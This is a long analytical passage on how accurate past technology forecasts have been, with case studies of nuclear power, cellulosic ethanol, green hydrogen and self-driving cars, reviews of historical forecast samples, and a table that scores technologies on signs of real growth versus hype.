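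Years of rapid growth had made forecasts of nuclear power less accurate. In 1962, forecasters expected the United States to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. By 1971 they expected 151 GW, and by 1974 they had cut this to 102 GW. The actual figure was about 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast was the closest. Goodman and Krymm remarked that the outlook had become "a function of the optimism of the forecaster" and of the date. Forecasts for 2000 also fell. By 1980 the IAEA was forecasting 1,030 to 1,650 GW, which was still three to five times too high. Anyone who noticed in the 1970s that the forecasts were falling could have predicted further cuts, just as critics of the solar projections later predicted further increases.

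### Cellulosic ethanol

Unlike nuclear power, which was an established industry when forecasters overestimated it, cellulosic ethanol had almost no commercial production when the US Congress set targets for it in 2007. Producers make this fuel from stalks, grass and wood instead of grain. The law required fuel suppliers to use renewable fuel in volumes that rose from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2022). Of the 2022 total, 16 billion gallons were to be cellulosic.

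The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, set the required cellulosic volume for 2022 at 0.63 billion gallons, or 4% of the original figure, in its *Final Volume Standards for 2020, 2021, and 2022*. Even this overstates the progress of the technology that Congress had in mind. Since 2014 the EPA has let gas from landfills and similar sources count as cellulosic fuel, and such gas made up nearly all of the 0.63 billion gallons.

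Congress expected a guaranteed market to create the supply of cellulosic biofuel, and it would hardly have written 16 billion gallons into law if it had thought 4% of that a likely result. Still, a legal target is different from a forecast, and Congress allowed for a shortfall by telling the EPA to lower the cellulosic volume whenever expected production was below the target. The International Energy Agency makes a similar distinction when it defends its solar scenarios.

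Cellulosic ethanol had a market, but the process failed at full scale. To make the fuel, a plant breaks open tough fibres with heat and chemicals, adds enzymes that turn cellulose into sugar, and ferments the sugar. Each step worked in the laboratory, but full-sized plants had to take in thousands of bales of crop waste, which were often wet and full of soil and stones. The waste clogged and wore out the machinery, and the plants ran far below capacity. Three large plants opened in the American Midwest in 2014 and 2015, with a combined capacity of about 75 million gallons a year. All three had stopped regular production by early 2020. Falling oil prices also hurt them. To reach 16 billion gallons a year, the industry would have needed about 640 plants of this size, all running at full capacity.

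The EPA's own short-term projections were also too high. It projected a few million gallons a year for 2010, 2011 and 2012, but producers delivered almost nothing. In January 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the 2012 figure because the agency had favored optimistic estimates to encourage the industry. The errors later became much smaller. Biofuels Digest's *EPA releases renewable fuel volumes* reports that the agency proposed 770 million gallons for 2022 but settled on 630 million. In 2023 it projected 1.09 billion cellulosic credits for 2024, each equivalent to a gallon of ethanol (EPA, 2025). *EPA revises 2024 cellulosic RVO to 1.1 billion RINs* (Voegele, 2025) reports that the agency then cut the requirement to 1.01 billion.

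EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) includes another cut, for 2025. The record of corrections is lopsided because refiners ask for one when a requirement is too high and have no reason to complain when it is too low. The repeated cuts therefore don't show that the errors all went in the same direction.

### Green hydrogen

Companies make green hydrogen by splitting water in an electrolyzer powered by renewable electricity. Governments hope it will replace fossil fuels in steelmaking, fertiliser production and other industries that cannot easily run on electricity. Hundreds of companies have announced the size and starting date of their projects, so researchers can compare what they promised with what they built.

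In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 green hydrogen projects over three years and found that companies finished only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule. An earlier version (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2024), which covered 137 projects, found 2% for 2022. Later data show no improvement. IT:U, an Austrian university, reports in *Hydrogen project evaluation* that companies delivered 4% of announced capacity on time, or 0.5 GW out of 12.5 GW.

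Down To Earth's *Huge gaps between green hydrogen ambitions and implementation* reports that, of the green hydrogen projects companies announced in 2021 for 2023, 86% fell behind schedule and 14% disappeared altogether. Two years is too short to tell how many of the delayed projects will ever produce hydrogen. Meanwhile, the capacity companies planned for 2030 nearly tripled in three years to 422 GW. If they finished 7% of that on time, they would have about 30 GW.

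The equipment works, and the main obstacle is a lack of buyers. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Green hydrogen* (2025) explains that green hydrogen remains expensive and that few customers are willing to pay for it. A fertilizer maker can get hydrogen more cheaply from natural gas, and its customers can't tell the difference. Without a firm buyer, a developer struggles to borrow, and without large orders, electrolyzer makers have little chance to lower their costs through experience. Solar power faced the same problem, and governments solved it by subsidizing the early market. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that without a carbon price, completing all the hydrogen projects planned for 2030 would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments have offered.

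Announcements are a poor substitute for a forecast because they are easy to make and may help a company win a subsidy or attract partners. Anyone who added them up and called the total an inside view would have been relying on the promoters' own plans, the mistake that reference class forecasting is meant to correct.

### Self-driving cars

Between 2016 and 2019, carmakers and technology companies made some of the best-known promises about self-driving cars. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

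In 2021, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was the only American company offering the general public rides without a human driver, and it offered them only in the suburbs of Phoenix. A year later, Ford and Volkswagen shut down their jointly backed self-driving company, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Anyone reviewing the forecasts then could reasonably have grouped self-driving cars with cellulosic ethanol as technologies that had fallen short.

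People who said driverless taxis would never arrive were wrong, as were those who expected them by 2021. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). By September 2026 its service was open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Zimmer's forecast that driverless cars would provide most rides is still far from true.

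Rare situations caused much of the delay in self-driving cars. A car that handles ordinary traffic perfectly must also cope with a police officer waving it through a red light, a flooded street or a child chasing a ball from behind a van. Each situation is unusual, but a large fleet encounters some of them every day. Success in ordinary driving was therefore a poor guide to how much work remained.

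Proving that self-driving cars are safe also takes a long time. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles. If self-driving cars were exactly as dangerous, they would have about a 5% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need about that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer by this measure. Waymo had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, according to Oh. Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, but no company could have collected enough by 2020 with a few hundred test cars.

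LEAP, the panel that also forecast the Millennium Prize Problems, asked what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and the median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland, the superforecaster whose answers on mathematics were bolder than the panel's, was much more cautious here. He assumed the share would double every year, which gave 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He thought the experts had assumed cars would spread as fast as AI improves, when companies have to build vehicles and win approval city by city. He also considered the effect of an accident and a regulatory backlash. With annual doubling, a single year without growth would halve the figure for 2030.

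Waymo provided around 150,000 rides a week in late 2024 and 500,000 a week in March 2026. If the ride-hailing market has stayed about the same size, the March figure was a little under 1% of all rides. Reaching Mayland's 2.2% would take about 1.2 million rides a week, and reaching the experts' 7.3% would take about 4 million. In February 2026 Waymo was aiming for 1 million weekly trips within the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), which adds that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

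Waymo would have to grow faster than it did between 2024 and early 2026 to average 4 million rides a week in 2027, unless Tesla or another rival supplied the rest. Its growth has slowed in California, which accounts for most of its rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, up 50% in a year. Rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, partly because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. In the third quarter, its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, and its remote staff stepped in to help about four times per 100 rides. The experts' median now looks too high and Mayland's figure looks about right, though 2027 hasn't begun.

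### The same institutions erred both ways

Readers cannot correct the International Energy Agency's forecasts by assuming that the agency is always too cautious or always too bold. Critics of its solar projections also accuse it of favouring nuclear power, yet the 2000 edition of its *World Energy Outlook* projected only 323 GW of nuclear capacity in 2020. That was 22% below the actual figure of 415 GW given in World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The association, which represents the industry, points out that its own forecast from 2000 was within 1%.

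In the main scenario of its 2025 Outlook, the agency now projects that nuclear capacity will reach 663 GW in 2040, about two thirds above the level at the end of 2025 after adjusting for different ways of counting. The world's nuclear capacity has risen by only about 5% since 2002.

The agency's numbers for carbon capture (collecting carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and storing it underground) were far too high. Its 2009 roadmap included 100 large projects by 2020, but fewer than thirty were operating by then. The roadmap set out what the world would need to do to limit climate change, so it was not a forecast. But the agency's ambitious climate scenarios for solar power were also not forecasts, and the world built more solar than they included, so a general reluctance to expect change cannot explain both results.

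The US Energy Information Administration admitted that its forecasts for 2000 were generally too high for oil, gas and renewable energy, but not for nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

An institution's duties may push its forecasts in one direction. The AEC was responsible for both developing and overseeing civilian nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration both regulates and promotes commercial space launches, and it overestimated demand for them between 1995 and 2017. New Space Economy's *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts* (2026) argues that this dual role makes optimism plausible but does not prove that anyone exaggerated on purpose. The EPA's early ethanol figures are a clearer case, since a court found that the agency had deliberately leaned toward optimism. No comparable duty explains why the International Energy Agency underestimated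 solar and overestimated carbon capture.

### Larger samples of old forecasts

These four technologies were picked because they disappointed, so they are as weak a guide to forecasts in general as solar power is. A fairer method is to collect forecasts from old documents first and look up the outcomes afterwards. The best-known collection comes from a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge these forecasts and found that fewer than half had come true by 2000.

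Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimates that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions came true. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. They also gave odds of up to five to one in favour for a separate list of "less likely" innovations, from which Muehlhauser infers that they thought each item on the main list was more than 83% likely. By this reading, they were hugely overconfident and expected too much change. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated predictions.

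Accuracy varied greatly by field. In Albright's review, about 80% of the predictions on computers and communication were right, against less than half in every other field. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes an older review by George Wise, who sorted forecasts into 18 fields and found that the share that had come true ranged from 18% in housing to 78% in the most accurate field. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but they could not explain why from their data. A single base rate for "technology forecasts" therefore hides large differences between fields, as the average overrun for energy projects hid differences between projects.

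The most careful study of long-range forecasts is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. Mullins collected 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 documents, and could check 435 of them. She counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted time, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. Of the 32 forecasts she checked from Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 succeeded, which is about the same rate and close to the result of Albright's panel. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best, at 48%. Those based on expert opinion did poorly, at 16%, though they all came from one 1964 document.

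Under this scoring, a forecast fails if the technology arrives far too early, too late or never, so not every failure is an overprediction. A 2016 forecast that driverless taxis would be common by 2021 had to come true by the middle of 2022 to count as a success, so it fails just as the forecast of human hibernation does.

Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Fye and colleagues. This comparison excludes technologies that never arrived, because nobody can calculate an error in years for something that has not happened. Among the technologies people forecast, overprediction was therefore probably more common than the even split suggests. This makes the split weaker evidence than it seems against the view that people usually expect too much of technology. The samples also have the opposite gap, because they cannot include important technologies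 that nobody forecast, and these are the most complete underpredictions.

Fye and colleagues also report that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. The essay *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression, based on reading old predictions rather than on a systematic count. It suggests that educated people at any given time underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists judged feasibility better but tended to expect things too soon. If this is right, the same technology can produce both kinds of error, as when educated people dismiss it, enthusiasts promise it within five years, and it arrives in fifteen. Self-driving cars fit this description fairly well.

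### Weaknesses of these samples

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this prediction, but the decade in which it did so depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Mullins had trouble judging another 1964 forecast, that soldiers would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, because the bazooka dates from 1942.

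Reviewers therefore score the forecasts that are easiest to score. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues, in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts and could verify only 1,055. Vague forecasts may come from more careless forecasters, which would make the verified half look better than the whole, but nobody knows whether they do.

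Muehlhauser complains mainly that the old forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, so reviewers usually can't check their calibration. Reviewers also rarely have a simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so they can't tell hard predictions from easy ones. Few of the forecasters expected anyone to check. One exception is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in 2018 published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run until 2050. He began grading himself publicly every year in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019).

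Famous examples are worse evidence than any of these samples, because people remember forecasts for being spectacularly wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting* discusses the physicist Enrico Fermi, who gave a nuclear chain reaction only about a 10% chance a few years before he produced one. Three decades later, the AEC expected at least 850 GW of American reactors. A writer can cite Fermi to show that experts are too timid or the AEC to show that they are too bold. Famous forecasters are also unrepresentative, because people who make a living from bold predictions have little reason to offer dull ones. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored the records of well-known futurists and rated the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%.

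### How many hyped technologies reach wide use

Another way to measure overprediction is to count how many of the technologies that attracted excitement reached wide use. The consultancy Gartner publishes a yearly chart, the hype cycle, which places emerging technologies on a curve that climbs to a peak of expectations, falls into disappointment and then recovers. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany went through the charts since 2000 and found more than 200 technologies. About a quarter appeared in only one year's chart, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as Gartner described.

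*The Economist* similarly estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of new technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use, and that about six in ten of those that fall into disappointment never recover. The overall success rate is higher than a fifth, because many technologies spread without a slump. Even so, a forecaster who knows only that a technology has gone from excitement to disappointment should probably give it less than an even chance of recovering.

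These counts depend on judgment at every step. Gartner's analysts decide which technologies to list and often rename or merge them, and there is no agreed number of users that makes a technology widely used. The date of the count also matters. A count made in 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen gave up on self-driving taxis, would probably have included them among the technologies that never recovered.

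## Signs that distinguished fast growth from hype

If most hyped technologies disappoint, a forecaster needs a way to recognise the exceptions. In 2022 a large group of skilled forecasters made predictions about both AI and climate technology. They underestimated AI and overestimated green hydrogen, so general advice to be bolder would have corrected the first mistake but worsened the second.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

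The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They forecast dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and went through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much.

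By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Those results include scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
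|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

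On climate technology, forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 32 times that amount and the median expert 60 times.

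The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in AI, hydrogen and air capture. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on the other two. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The trend rule's average accuracy on such questions does not show that it would have been right about AI or hydrogen.

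A useful sign would have led these forecasters, in October 2022, to expect more of AI and less of hydrogen. Some of the eight candidates below are much more reliable than others.

### A long record of improvement

Technologies that become steadily cheaper for decades have usually done so through many separate improvements, so progress can continue when one runs out. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that costs sometimes change direction abruptly, but they found that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasts from past costs useless.

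Solar prices give an idea of how long a record should be to distinguish a trend from chance. The logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. After nine years, the standard error of the estimated trend is 0.15/√9, or 0.05, so the trend is two standard errors away from zero. Good and bad years can come in runs, which makes the required record somewhat longer, so ten years is a reasonable minimum for a technology like solar.

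A technology's track record helps distinguish fast growth from hype only if it covers cost or performance. Capacity can grow while a product gets more expensive, as long as governments and utilities keep ordering it. Nuclear capacity grew rapidly before 1975, even as American reactors became more expensive.

Steady improvement is also too common to single out transformative technologies. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential improvement in every technology they studied, though at very different speeds. They quote Bill Gates, by contrast, as calling such improvement "rare" and blaming computers for spoiling people's expectations. One of the longest records in Farmer and Lafond's data is for American milk, which became about 2% cheaper a year over 79 years. At that rate a price takes 35 years to halve, compared with seven for solar modules. A long trend is a reason to expect further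 improvement, but forecasters still have to ask how much difference that improvement would make.

### Small, simple units made in large numbers

Matching the capacity of a one-gigawatt nuclear reactor takes about 2.5 million solar panels of 400 watts each. The panel maker can test a change in the factory, see the result within weeks and apply it to the next million panels. A reactor builder may wait ten years to learn whether a new design is an improvement.

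Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) tested this idea across a wide range of energy technologies in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*. They call a technology granular if its units are small and cheap, and lumpy if they are large and expensive. Granular technologies took less time than lumpy ones to go from 1% to 50% of their market, and their costs fell faster with experience. In a set of 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to increase with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, but decrease with size for solar and wind farms.

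Unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in how quickly technologies spread, and unit size accounted for only 33% of the variation in how fast their costs fell. Builders of large plants can also save money by making each plant bigger, regardless of practice, so Wilson and colleagues removed the effect of unit size and recalculated how much costs fell with each doubling of the number of units. Size again accounted for 33% of the variation, in a smaller sample.

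Several technologies don't fit the pattern of small units spreading quickly and getting cheaper. Cars are fairly small units but spread slowly, because they needed roads, fuel stations and new habits. Coal power plants are huge, yet their costs fell for decades, and almost three quarters of the reduction in the United States between 1908 and 1970 came from building them bigger. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* points out that small units can spread faster but that their growth is harder to project, because it depends on many conditions that differ between countries.

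Size may matter mainly because large products tend to be complicated and built to order. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates and argued that two characteristics explain much of the difference between technologies. One is design complexity, which depends on how many parts a product has and how strongly they affect each other. The other is the need for customization, or how much makers must adapt the product to each place. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), the comparison covered 12 low-carbon technologies, with solar panels as a success and biomass power as a disappointment.

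In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, a podcast interview with Roberts, Schmidt suggested judging a technology's complexity by how many others have to change when you replace one part with a better one. A bigger phone battery of the same voltage needs no other changes, but longer blades can destroy a wind turbine if the other parts stay the same. Technologies also differ in how much customization they need. A solar panel looks much the same in India and in Switzerland, while the design of a biomass plant depends on what the local farmers and foresters can supply.

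A product can be too simple for its cost to fall quickly, though. Schmidt's example is the stone axe, which takes perhaps five steps to make and so offers few chances to save money. A solar panel is also a simple object, but making one takes hundreds of steps. On this account, costs should fall fastest for products that are easy to design and complicated to manufacture. Schmidt described this as an early result from unpublished work.

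The framework would have helped forecast the cost of air capture. Schmidt complained that most papers on the subject borrowed solar's learning rate of 20 to 25%, although an air capture plant will never be as small or as easy to mass-produce as a solar module. He did not think the framework could distinguish a rate of 12% from one of 15%, but it could distinguish 10% from 25%. After ten doublings of production, costs would be 35% of their starting level at a 10% learning rate and 6% at a 25% rate.

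### Costs that fall with experience

Falling costs and growing sales can reinforce each other. A forecaster can check whether this is already happening by measuring the learning rate and the growth of production separately.

Battery production grew fast, and costs fell sharply with each doubling of production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) gives a cost reduction of 28% per doubling and production growth of 60% a year. Together these rates imply that prices should fall by about 20% a year, compared with the 16% that BloombergNEF recorded after 2010. The study also cites 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price they reached in 2024.

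Building more of a technology can also make it more expensive. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* covers all 514 geothermal power plants built since 1950 and has cost data for 206 of them. Each doubling of capacity raised costs by about 20% (90% confidence interval 3% to 41%). Developers used up the hottest and shallowest sites first, so they later had to drill deeper for less heat. What a drilling crew learned about one kind of rock was often of little use elsewhere.

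Costs fell by 18% with each doubling in the United States, although that estimate is uncertain, and rose by 53% in New Zealand. American projects often sit in large, uniform rock formations and benefit from the oil industry's drilling skills. Nuclear construction costs also varied by country, without any geological cause. They stayed stable or fell when France and South Korea built standard designs in series, and they rose in the United States, where each utility ordered its own version. A learning rate therefore depends partly on who is building and under what rules, so a forecaster cannot assume that one country's rate will hold for the world.

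Rising costs do not always prevent growth. Nuclear power and the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power station smoke became more expensive with experience, but Wilson and colleagues note that both still spread because of strong government support. Such growth depends on continued support, which nuclear power lost in much of the West.

### Paying users and growing investment

Someone who pays for a product has judged that it is useful now. Farmer and Lafond mention that solar cells were first put to practical use on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, when a watt of solar capacity cost a few hundred dollars. The satellite's builders were willing to pay that much because they couldn't power it by cable. Germany and Spain later subsidized solar power by paying owners for the electricity they delivered. Such a subsidy is still evidence that the product works, because owners are paid only if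 their panels produce electricity.

Announcements and stated intentions are much weaker evidence, as the delayed green hydrogen projects showed. Surveys of buying intentions also overestimate how many people later buy, as Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*.

Orders for nuclear reactors were weaker evidence of lasting growth than sales of electric cars and solar panels. By 1974, utilities had ordered and paid for reactors, many of which were already producing electricity. But a utility orders a reactor years before it knows the final cost, so the order reflects what it expects to pay. Repeat orders from customers who had already received the bill would have been better evidence. Sales of electric cars and solar panels met this stricter test because buyers knew the price and could use the product within months.

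Growing investment is the least useful of the eight signs. It speeds up progress by funding factories and research, but investors put money into cellulosic ethanol, self-driving cars and nuclear power as readily as into solar panels, because they respond to the same enthusiasm that produces the high forecasts. Wilson and colleagues cite research from the 1960s which found that new industrial processes spread faster when they were more profitable and required a smaller investment. That finding concerns how much a single buyer has to risk, not the total invested in a field, which may be large only because each project is expensive.

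Investment is more informative when it increases something already shown to drive progress. If performance has improved by a regular amount with each doubling of spending, another doubling gives forecasters reason to expect another improvement. Without such a record, more money may fund more attempts without producing progress.

### Permissions and partial reliability

A technology that needs many outside permissions can spread only as fast as the slowest of them. When rules differ between places, makers also have to redesign the product for each one, which interrupts learning. One geothermal developer, interviewed for the study of experience rates, said, "Regulations, permitting and subsidy are more complicated than geology." Waymo has to win approval for its driverless taxis city by city, while a company that improves a language model can offer it in most countries the same day.

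This sign has many exceptions. Mobile phone networks needed radio licences in every country and still spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Permissions slow a technology most when officials have a reason to refuse, such as the risk of a fatal accident, and much less when governments want the product and can approve it in bulk.

Early versions of a technology that tolerates partial reliability can find buyers while the makers are still fixing the faults. If 1% of the panels in a solar farm fail, for example, the farm loses about 1% of its output. A cellulosic ethanol plant is less tolerant because it passes its material through several stages, and when one stops, the rest must soon stop too. If each of five stages runs 80% of the time and they break down independently, all five run together only 33% of the time. Makers of this kind of technology have to fix nearly all the faults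 before they can sell much.

One possible sign that a technology will grow fast is that it is useful before it is fully reliable. A language model that answers most questions correctly scores well on a benchmark and is useful to someone who can check the answers, but a driverless taxi that handles only most junctions correctly is dangerous. People who used progress in AI to forecast self-driving cars overlooked this difference. However, no large comparison of technologies has tested whether usefulness at partial reliability predicts fast growth, so the argument for this sign relies on reasoning about why it would matter and a few examples.

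### Forecasts that keep moving one way

Several revisions of a forecast in one direction suggest that another will follow. Checking for this sign, which is Nordhaus's test, requires no knowledge of the technology. It worked for the official solar projections and for the nuclear forecasts after 1974.

Forecasts of AI progress showed the same pattern over a shorter period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that began in 2021, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters underestimated progress again.

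The earlier history of nuclear forecasts shows that repeated upward revisions are not a reliable sign of fast growth on their own. Between 1962 and 1971, forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 nearly quadrupled. Someone who extrapolated from those revisions in 1971 would have predicted another increase, but the forecast was already almost three times too high. Forecasters may keep raising a number because they are catching up with good news or because they are encouraging each other. One can tell which by checking whether forecasts for dates that have already passed turned out too low. By 1974, those for nuclear power were turning out too high.

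### Scoring the technologies

The table scores each technology on every sign except revisions, based on what people could have known when the forecast was made. A clear sign gets 1, a partial or doubtful one ½ and a missing one 0. A long trend means at least ten years of measured improvement in cost or performance. Revisions have a separate column because they can go up or down, and "unclear" means the record is too limited to judge.

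| Technology and forecast date | Long trend | Small units | Learning | Paying users | Investment | Few permissions | Partial reliability | Score | Revisions | Result against forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, 2014 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Up | Far higher |
| Electric cars, 2019 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 6½ | Unclear | Higher |
| Processor clock speed, 2004 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Unclear | Far below trend |
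| AI benchmarks, 2022 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Up | Higher |
| Green hydrogen, 2022 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3½ | Unclear | Lower |
| Direct air capture, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 2½ | Unclear | Far lower |
| Nuclear power, 1974 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Up, then down | Far lower |
| Self-driving cars, 2016 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Unclear | Years late |
| Cellulosic ethanol, 2007 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1½ | Unclear | Far lower |

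The technologies that exceeded their forecasts have higher scores than those that fell short, with one exception. Processor clock speed had nearly every sign and then stopped rising. None of the signs measures how close a technology is to a physical limit. Engineers at Intel warned publicly about overheating as early as 2001, so a forecaster who asked about limits could have anticipated the problem.

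The scores for AI involve the most guesswork. AI systems had improved for a decade by October 2022, but the benchmarks in the tournament were at most a few years old. Training a large model was expensive, although copying it cost almost nothing. Performance had risen fairly regularly with computing power, a pattern similar to a learning curve but not the same. A few companies sold access to language models, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November.

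Green hydrogen also partly meets several of these criteria. Electrolyzer stacks are made in factories, but the plant around them requires a good deal of construction on site. *The structure of technological learning* treats the plant's costs separately from those of the stacks. The cost record was short and erratic, and few customers would pay extra for green hydrogen.

AI scored only a point and a half higher than green hydrogen, so someone who marked AI half a point lower on three signs would have scored them equally. The table supports a 2022 forecast that leaned toward AI and away from hydrogen, but it gives much stronger grounds for doubting air capture than for predicting an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

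### Hindsight, few cases and overlapping signs

Anyone who scores these technologies today knows how they turned out. The rule that only cost and performance count as a trend is sensible, but it happens to exclude nuclear power's rapid growth in capacity. An enthusiast in 1974 might have given nuclear power a full mark for its trend and half a mark for expected learning, raising its score from 2 to 3½, the same as green hydrogen. It would still have scored well below solar, mainly because reactors are large, need many permissions and must not fail.

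In 2022, Vartanova and colleagues asked 678 American adults about 65 consumer products, then tried to predict how many people owned each one from ratings of its usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social approval. They predicted ownership of each product using data from the other 64. The average error was 12.0 percentage points with the human ratings, compared with 14.4 for a prediction based only on how long the product had been on sale. With ratings from two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the error fell to 7.1 and 7.5 points. But the models had learned from texts written after most of these products had succeeded or failed, so they may have rated the successes more favourably. The human raters could have done so too, since the products were already on the market.

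The number of cases is also small. Leaving out clock speed, three technologies in the table beat their forecasts and five fell short. If coin tosses decided which of the eight had a sign, that sign would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching the results perfectly. Someone who tried 50 such signs would have an 18% chance of finding at least one perfect match. Few permissions is the only sign in the table for which all three successes and none of the five disappointments have a full mark. Given the example of mobile phones, part of that match is probably luck.

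The signs also overlap. Small units make learning faster, learning produces a long trend of falling costs, and lower costs attract paying users. A forecaster who counts each of these as separate evidence will become too confident. Suppose that 20% of similar technologies reach wide use, and that each sign is twice as common among the successes as among the failures. Three independent signs would multiply the odds of success by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. If all three reflect the same fact, they only double the odds, to 1:2, which is a probability of 33%.

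Averaging the signs in groups reduces the double counting. Long trend, small units and learning concern how the technology improves, paying users and investment concern money, and the remaining two concern obstacles to use. Adding up the three group averages leaves the order of the technologies in the table almost unchanged, except that it separates nuclear power from self-driving cars. The order therefore does not depend on counting improvement three times, but grouping cannot correct for bias in the individual marks.

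Many of these technologies also belong to one industry and one period. Cheap loans, climate policy and Chinese manufacturing all helped solar panels, batteries and electric cars, so the success of these three is not strong evidence for a general rule.

### A test on future cases

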